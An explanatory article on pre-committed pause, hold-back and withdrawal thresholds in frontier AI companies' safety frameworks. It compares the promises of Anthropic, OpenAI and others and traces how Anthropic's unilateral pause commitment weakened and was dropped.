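# Pre-committed pause and withdrawal thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

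## What is a pre-committed pause or withdrawal threshold?

A pre-committed pause or withdrawal threshold is a finding about an AI model that its developer has specified in advance and promised to act on by halting the model's training, keeping it from the public, or withdrawing it from people who already use it. Companies make these promises in **safety frameworks**, published policies that identify severe risks from their most capable models and state how the companies will respond. The earliest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), took effect that September. It committed the company to managing catastrophic risks, defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025 in an update to its *Common Elements of Frontier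 AI Safety Policies* (2024).

### Where a developer can stop

The frameworks cover **frontier models**, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the best in existence. A developer builds such a model in stages and can stop at any of them, but loses much more by stopping at some stages than at others.

In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound, from which it acquires broad knowledge. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pausing here may leave expensive machines idle, but nobody outside the company depends on the model yet. In post-training, developers refine the raw model, often by reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't.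 They already alternate this training with testing, so they have natural points at which to pause.

The company can then have its own staff use the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know very little about this internal use. A **pause** stops training, testing or internal use until a stated condition is met. **Holding back** means keeping a finished model unreleased or giving it only to selected users. **Withdrawal** means removing or restricting a model that people outside the company already use. A company that runs the model on its own servers can cut off access, but one that has published the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned) cannot, because anyone may hold a copy.

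A promise about one stage may not restrict the others. For example, a company can keep a model off the market for a year while training a stronger one.

### If-then commitments

Most of these promises are **if-then commitments**. Once a model can do X, its developer must have mitigations Y working, and will postpone release or further development as long as they are missing. These mitigations, or **safeguards**, include filters on what users may ask, monitoring of how they use the model, and protection of the weights against theft. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the idea, and Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on it, stated it most plainly in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

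Karnofsky gives an example involving weapons of mass destruction. The capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he roughly defines this as a chance of success above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model has this ability may release it only in ways that reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

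A **precommitment** binds a company now to an action that it may later be tempted to avoid. In a **discretionary pause**, the company's leaders decide at the time, with no prior rule requiring them to pause. The argument for precommitment is that this is a bad time to decide, because the company has already paid for the model and its rivals may be close behind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues more mildly in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds that decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc without predefined thresholds.

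The conditional form also has political appeal. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can accept an if-then commitment because they think the condition will be met, while people who think the danger is remote can accept it because they expect it to require little beyond some testing. This compromise depends on tests that work, and METR conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Karnofsky added that the form suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

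### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to the same voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text in an archive of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not apply mitigations that kept risks below the thresholds.

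That pledge is stronger than many accounts of voluntary AI policy would lead one to expect, because it covers development as well as release. But it leaves much to the companies. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges its own remaining risk. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. Governments intended to provide firmer limits. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, but not all signatories followed through. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published a framework.

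### The seven parts of a trigger

A threshold could make a company stop only as part of a larger rule, the **trigger**. A complete trigger has seven parts. The right-hand column below contains an invented example, which reads from top to bottom as a single promise about biological weapons.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | We will recruit volunteers with a college education but no relevant training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and record how many in each half complete a harmless task as hard as making a biological weapon. |
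| Cut-off | If more than 10% of those with the model succeed, and they do better than the volunteers without it, |
| Judge | in the finding of a named outside laboratory, |
| Required action | we will stop training the model, end our staff's access to it and remove it from sale |
| Deadline | within 72 hours. |
| Restart condition | We will resume when the same laboratory reports that an expert team, given 500 hours, failed to extract the advice from the model. |
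| Rule for amendment | We may change this clause only by a vote of our board, with 90 days' public notice, and never while a trial or a pause is under way. |

A threshold needs a measurable quantity. A promise to act if the model "becomes dangerous" can't be tested, and two honest employees could look at the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. Choosing the quantity is hard, and the Frontier Model Forum compares several. Computing power used in training is easy to count, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. Estimated risk, such as the yearly probability of a given number of deaths, comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators can use such figures because they have records of failures, but AI developers have no comparable history. Most frameworks use capability, which is easier to test than risk and closer to harm than computing power,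 though it leaves out the circumstances in which people will use the model. Another option is to start from a catastrophic outcome and ask whether the model would uniquely enable some scenario leading to it.

Even with capability chosen, the trial in the invented clause would be slow and expensive. Karnofsky's primer describes the usual substitute, which is to ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. This is much easier than coaching a novice, so a failing mark is reassuring, but a pass doesn't show that the model could coach one. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes keeping some "limit evals" in reserve, which are tests about as hard as the dangerous act itself that a developer could run once a model passes the easier tests.

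Without a *cut-off*, the laboratory reports that 14% of the volunteers succeeded, and people start arguing over whether that is a lot after they have seen the number. Few companies commit to figures, but xAI, in the framework that METR quoted in December 2025, made release conditional on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries.

If the clause names no *judge*, the people who built the model or who need to sell it are likely to make the decision. Even if the clause names one, the judge may be the chief executive. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reports criticism from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, who contrasted this with medicines, where a regulator has the final say over whether a product reaches the market.

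The *required action* is where vague drafting does the most damage, and the damage may stay hidden until someone asks what exactly must stop.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeded its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but it did not promise to pause development, and it did not make clear whether "deploy" covered use by its own staff. Under Google's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky's primer quotes, if a model reached the threshold before safeguards were ready, Google would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so Google could meet the commitment by testing again.

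A clause with no *deadline* lets a company delay acting without breaking its commitment. Pretraining lasts weeks or months, so a company that took two months to convene the right meeting could finish the run before deciding whether to pause it.

Without a *restart condition*, a commitment to pause can fail in two ways. Leaders may end the pause when they lose patience, whether or not anything has improved. Or they may be reluctant to admit that the model has passed the threshold, because they see no way to resume afterward. According to Times of AI, Anthropic has proposed that developers set the criteria for resuming in advance, along with the conditions for stopping.

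Last, a company with no *rule for amendment* can rewrite the clause as soon as it starts to bind. Some freedom to amend is reasonable because the science is young, and Anthropic used that freedom in February 2026 to drop the best-known promise to pause. In 2023, METR had suggested a narrower exception, under which a developer could continue past its limits if it believed that rivals' continued scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

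### How a call for safeguards becomes a stop

The invented clause requires a company to stop. Most of the thresholds that Bengio and colleagues tabulate call for more safeguards instead, so a company has to stop only if those safeguards aren't ready in time.

In METR's biological example, what a developer must stop doing depends on which safeguard is missing. If it cannot prevent users from getting help with a weapon, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it must secure them as well as it can and avoid developing further models with such capabilities until its security improves. Withholding the model from the public would not help in the second case, because unreleased weights can still be stolen.

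The length of the pause depends on how far the safeguards lag behind the dangerous capability. Suppose a company expects its model to reach the capability in six months and the safeguards to be ready in ten. It has then committed to pausing for four months. If its engineers finish the safeguards in five months, it does not have to pause. The pause may also have to start before the model reaches the threshold, because a model that has the capability is already worth stealing. Karnofsky therefore expects that a developer without adequate safeguards would have to pause once warning signs appeared.

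Some thresholds require a company to stop as soon as they are reached. In the framework that METR quoted in December 2025, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The mechanism is the same as for other thresholds, except that the company has to stop because it does not yet know which safeguards would make it safe to continue, and it may not know for a long time. METR anticipated such cases in 2023 and thought an indefinite pause might be the right commitment for them.

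### Two expectations

METR and Karnofsky expected public thresholds to make it harder for a company to continue past the point where it said it would stop, and to encourage it to start work early on the measures that would let it continue. Karnofsky imagines a company that predicts a dangerous capability will arrive in a given number of years and staffs its security and misuse teams to be ready by then. He cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next tier of safeguards in time.

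The rival expectation is that thresholds substitute for a plan to stop. A company that has published a threshold can point to it when asked what it would do about a dangerous model, so it may feel less pressure to work out the rest, such as who shuts down the training run, what paying customers use in the meantime, and how long the company can afford to wait. A **contingency plan** sets out who does what, with which resources, once a threshold is crossed. A company could write all seven parts of a trigger without having such a plan.

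Cases in which the safeguards were ready do little to show whether thresholds make companies stop or have replaced planning. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed capability thresholds, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. A supporter can fairly count that as success, and a sceptic can fairly reply that it never tested the promise to stop. A better test is a case where the safeguards are late and the model is valuable. If thresholds make companies stop, the company pauses on its published terms and its staff know what to do. If thresholds have replaced planning, the company would probably interpret the test results generously, rush through an amendment, or improvise a stop.

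## What do AI companies' safety frameworks now promise when a threshold is crossed?

Developers usually promise to strengthen safeguards and publish a report when a model crosses a threshold, but they seldom promise to halt development. Among seven large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI), OpenAI and Meta make the clearest promises to halt, each for a narrow class of models. Anthropic once promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did. It now promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals are doing.

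Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones will set the pace. It has since amended the policy four times, most recently with version 3.4, effective 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 framework.

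| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 2026 | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025 |
| Training | "Will delay" in two scenarios that depend on rivals; otherwise "would strongly consider pausing" | Will "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Internal use | Will publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Requires a safety review before staff use a model for practical work (a practice OpenAI described in November 2026) |
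| Release | Same terms as training | Must have safeguards working first at the High level |
| Models already released | No clause on withdrawal | No clause on withdrawal |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| Effect of a rival's conduct | Can end the duty to delay | "May adjust" requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
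| Who amends the text | The board, after consulting the trust | OpenAI itself |

### What the verbs leave open

The word "will" creates a duty that an outsider can check afterwards. When Anthropic writes that it "will delay" development "as needed", it has to delay, but it decides for itself how long. For every other situation, it says it "would strongly consider pausing", which obliges its leaders only to think about it, so they could decide to carry on and still have kept their word. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it had added wording to this effect to make clear that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, a freedom any company has without a policy.

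xAI's "may" has the same weakness. In the text that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which permits something that xAI could do anyway. OpenAI's "may adjust", by contrast, permits the company to loosen its own rules. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Of these, an outsider could easily verify only the public acknowledgement.

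In most cases, the insiders who would bear the commercial cost of a pause also decide whether to pause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make "the ultimate determination". They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, only if their case for going ahead rests largely on the danger that rivals' models already pose. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has the Safety Advisory Group review the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then make a recommendation to the company's leaders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with this group and overseen by a board committee. That could mean that the group sees every decision or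 only those that someone chooses to bring to it.

### Anthropic's Appendix A

Anthropic's two commitments to delay appear in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, which the company defines as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A model doesn't qualify just because it could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. For a model with that ability, Anthropic says it "will maintain or improve" the safeguards it already uses. It expects these safeguards to be good enough but says it can't guarantee that, and it doesn't promise to stop if they fail.

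One of the appendix's three scenarios, "Anthropic in the lead", applies when the company has developed a highly capable model, or will imminently do so, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic then delays development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, even without clear evidence that the lead is gone. For example, if Anthropic paused with its safeguards ten months from completion and a rival announced a comparable model four months later, Anthropic could resume with six months of safety work still to do.

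The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed the protection these competitors achieve, "as far as we can tell", and will delay until it does. Such evidence is hard to get because companies keep their monitoring and their defences against theft largely secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

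"General upleveling" applies when a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to catch up, but says it "will not necessarily delay" in the meantime.

If four companies were close to the threshold, three of them careful and one careless, neither of Anthropic's commitments would apply. Anthropic would not be alone in the lead, as the first requires, and the careless company could not show that it had contained the risk, as the second requires. Anthropic might still choose to delay, but it would not have to, even though its critics and its own staff worry about this sort of race.

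In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which meant waiting if it was unsure of its safeguards. Appendix A now allows a company to proceed when it is unsure about its rivals. Even in version 2.2, however, Anthropic had reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

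### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic gives two ways to meet the threshold underlying the definition of "highly capable." The first is a set of models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it interprets as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

For that, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at double the earlier pace. It compares the new pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

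"Double" here means as much progress in one year as one would otherwise see in two. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give a 9-fold "effective scale-up", roughly as if the developer had kept the old algorithms and used 9 times the computing power. A second year like it multiplies the total by 9 again:

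9 × 9 = 81

A developer that fits both years into one has therefore achieved an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), because each year's gains build on the last. Progress at *r* times the baseline rate gives a scale-up of 9 to the power *r*. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an outside estimate from METR, which spent eleven weeks investigating the company's internal research. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If those scores track effective scale-up, 1.9 corresponds to about 65-fold a year in Anthropic's example, with an interval of 27-fold to about 470-fold. The threshold of 81-fold a year is well within that interval.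 METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and concluded that most of it was probably due to AI.

Even people with access to the same data disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating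 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the later findings and thought that Anthropic had crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic told American securities regulators in a filing that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected of future models and by its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet it. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since the rule covers what the company expects as well as what it observes. Including expectations is sensible because benchmarks register faster research only after the research is done, so a company that waited for them would decide late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most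 informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic "will" complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It will also become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and publish reports reviewed by at least one independent expert. None of these promises has a deadline or requires a halt.

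It is unclear whether Appendix A now requires a delay. Its commitments concern a highly capable *model*, whereas Anthropic's finding concerned the pace of progress and future models. The phrase "will imminently develop" may cover those models, but according to Zinner, the filing did not identify them or give dates. A delay under the lead scenario would also require clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" have such a model, and Appendix A does not define "soon." OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If sixteen months counts as soon, Anthropic can meet its most demanding threshold without having to delay under that scenario. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating the implications.

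Anthropic had also reworded the test twice before then. In April it clarified that the doubling referred to progress in capabilities. In July it ruled out cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes. If a chip shortage slowed research and AI tools exactly made up for the loss, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, even though the July change had made it harder to reach, which is some evidence that the rewording was not meant to evade the limit.

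### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels for each, High and Critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI must secure a system at the High level before deploying it. OpenAI must halt development only at the Critical level. It first assigned that level in September 2026, to a model called Astra, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

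OpenAI's framework requires a far larger acceleration in self-improvement than Anthropic's does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds, which is an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines. But at five times the baseline rate, Anthropic's 9-fold annual gain would become about 59,000-fold, and the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic would fall far short of that rate.

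OpenAI's framework is weakest on how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Shortly after its publication, ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised its clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards said almost nothing about the level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". Others have rated those sections more kindly because OpenAI states what safeguards against misuse should do: resist attempts to get around them, detect harmful use, and limit access to trusted users. Both views seem right, since a company can describe what its safeguards should do without saying how much evidence it needs that they work.

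OpenAI now does more than its framework requires. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages, from research in isolated environments to use by staff and then by the public, with a safety review before each advance. The company has also extended its monitoring, which according to Constantin adds about 20% to its use of computing power. The review before staff use fills a gap, since many promises elsewhere cover only release. But until OpenAI writes these practices into its framework, it can drop them without amending that document.

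Both companies also keep separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, and called the *Preparedness Framework* its foundation. Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025. The critic Nathan Calvin calls Anthropic's document weaker than its main policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal use, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

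### Marks for the promise to halt

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, is the broadest comparison of these promises. It grades twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. METR's *Common Elements* describes what the frameworks share but does not grade them.

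Each company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means that its framework does not mention the matter, 50% that it covers the matter moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% that it could hardly do better. The researchers gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". One person scored each group of criteria first, and two others reviewed all the marks for consistency.

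The marks were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers chose a demanding standard, so a low mark doesn't by itself show neglect. It is more telling that, by their calculation, a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

One criterion was whether a company would pause development if it could not achieve the safeguards it required. The highest score was 50%, which four companies received, and the other eight received 25% or less. The table gives the seven large developers' scores for the frameworks they had in 2025. Anthropic's framework has since changed, and the others may have too.

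| Company | What it promised | Mark on halting | Executive risk officer | Overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | To pause training of more capable models, and to withdraw a model as a last resort | 50% | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI (version 2) | To "halt further development" at the Critical level | 50% | None | 33% |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail, for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | 50% | None | 21% |
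| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | 50% | None | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards that it "may include", in discretionary wording | 25% or less | None | 20% |
| Amazon | Not to deploy without appropriate safeguards, with no promise to pause development | 25% or less | None | 18% |
| Microsoft | To test a model again with its safeguards in place | 25% or less | A related role, without detail | 18% |

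Meta's promise to stop can also depend on what rivals do, because it covers only models that "uniquely" enable a harm. Once another model can enable the same harm, the promise may no longer apply, even though Meta's model is as dangerous as before.

The marks on halting are too coarse to rank the four leaders. xAI's "may" received the same mark as OpenAI's "halt", although the researchers called xAI's commitment heavily hedged. The scale has no step between 25% and 50%. The overall marks also depend on what is measured. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also counted safety work outside the frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI had a stake in G42's third-place result because it had helped write that company's framework, a role it disclosed.

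A company can also do less than its framework promises. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. The researchers add that Grok 4's scores on hacking tests exceeded limits xAI had set in a draft of its framework. The final version, published in August 2025, had no such limits.

Anthropic's 50% score was for an earlier version of its framework. Under version 3.4, its promise to pause training depends on its rivals, and it no longer promises to withdraw a model as a last resort. The same scorers would probably now give it a lower mark on halting, even though Anthropic has since given outside reviewers a larger role and publishes a log of every change it makes.

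## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause whatever its rivals did?

Anthropic dropped the promise because it had come to think that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones would carry on and the world would be less safe. It had also found that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous, and that governments were slow to make all companies stop together. Critics reply that people had trusted the promise, and that competition was exactly what it should have withstood. They have a point, though the promise had been getting weaker since 2024.

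### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Its models were then at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to do much harm. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for that level.

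The company also worked out when a pause would start. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, when the model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model fell just short of the trigger at one test, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

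If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If it found one, it would write better tests and amend the policy before continuing. Otherwise, training would wait until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and built the protections against theft and escape which that level required. If a model had already overshot the threshold, staff would lock down its weights at once, and executives would consider deleting them.

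Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned rivals twice. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic refused to count other companies' models as part of the baseline. It wrote that another model's posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom", so it had foreseen the pressure it would later cite. The other passage made an exception for an "extreme emergency", which would not have covered an ordinary competitor with a better product. It applied to cases such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

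In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. But the board could amend the policy, so the promise would hold only as long as the board chose to keep it.

### How the promise weakened

When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But it changed much of how it would carry out that commitment. According to Anthropic's log of changes, it replaced its fixed tests with a written argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It required testing every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had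 forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could say with confidence how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic also added steps between a threshold and a pause. If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. The company would withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one, or delete the weights, only if these measures failed. It would still pause the pretraining of an equally capable model until its security was good enough. Interim measures are sensible, but they gave leaders another way to decide that a pause was unnecessary.

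The most important change concerned rivals. This version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less protected rival had passed a threshold or was about to, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic would then have to invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the American government. The exception, which had covered a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, now covered any careless competitor. Read strictly, the promise to pause whatever ordinary rivals did therefore lasted about thirteen months, although the policy still opened with the unconditional wording in March 2025.

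Two smaller changes followed that spring. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, so that it would always know what came next when it reached a level. In March it dropped this promise, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeated the filters was more likely to make this possible than theft by an employee. The reasoning may well be right, but the timing fits thezvi's complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements tended to change when they became inconvenient.

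Version 3.0 dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic divided its safeguards into those it would maintain regardless of other companies and those it recommended for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Protection against theft by hostile states moved to the second group. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which set public goals on which it would grade itself, and Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which it would assess the danger from its models and justify going ahead. The only remaining promises to delay were the two in Appendix A, both conditional on rivals. In a new version on 2 April, Anthropic added its reminder that it was still free to pause in other circumstances, and described that version's changes as mostly clarifications.

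Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had in use but changed its default for future ones. Williams and Freund explain that it used to start from strong future safeguards and lower them if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

### The case for dropping it

Anthropic put a collective-action problem at the centre of version 3.0. If one developer pauses and others don't, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in remarks quoted by thezvi that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Suppose four companies have models that could each help a terrorist make a weapon, and one of them pauses. The terrorist can use any of the other three, so the danger hardly falls. The company that paused loses revenue, staff and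 access to the most advanced models, which it needs for its safety research. If it was the most careful of the four, the average level of care at the frontier also falls.

Anthropic knew in 2023 that a single company might not be able to implement some of the later safeguards alone. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explained that it had hoped the danger would be obvious by the time it needed those safeguards, and that governments would then help put them in place everywhere. Each threshold was meant to warn the whole industry. Anthropic would cross it first, install its own safeguards, and show everyone else the evidence.

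The evidence about risk turned out to be too weak to easily persuade a competitor or a legislature to stop. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests alone don't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before it finished. Anthropic could take precautions itself despite this uncertainty, and it did.

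American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the upper safety levels looked out of reach. Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Waiting for that might have meant a pause of unknown length that only others could end. Anthropic could have quietly avoided this by making the upper levels, which were still largely undefined, easy to meet, but it said that would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

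Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also justified the change on grounds of honesty. This argument is harder to answer than the one about competition. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold know that a "yes" could stop the company's main work, so they have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't yet. That incentive can distort the measurements used to make the decision. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three choices. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise but used its exception, which would have encouraged it to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and put something in its place. They disliked the revision at first but came to see the third choice as the best.

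This is a good case against promising to pause alone whatever happens, but a much weaker one for promising as little as Anthropic now does. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have committed to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability, neither of which would have made it fall behind its rivals. They also note that if the problem is collective action, the solution is regulation, and that Anthropic's lobbying seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had already written on the day of its release that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. Some of his critics answered that Anthropic's leaders had helped make it unlikely by publicly dismissing the idea of a pause.

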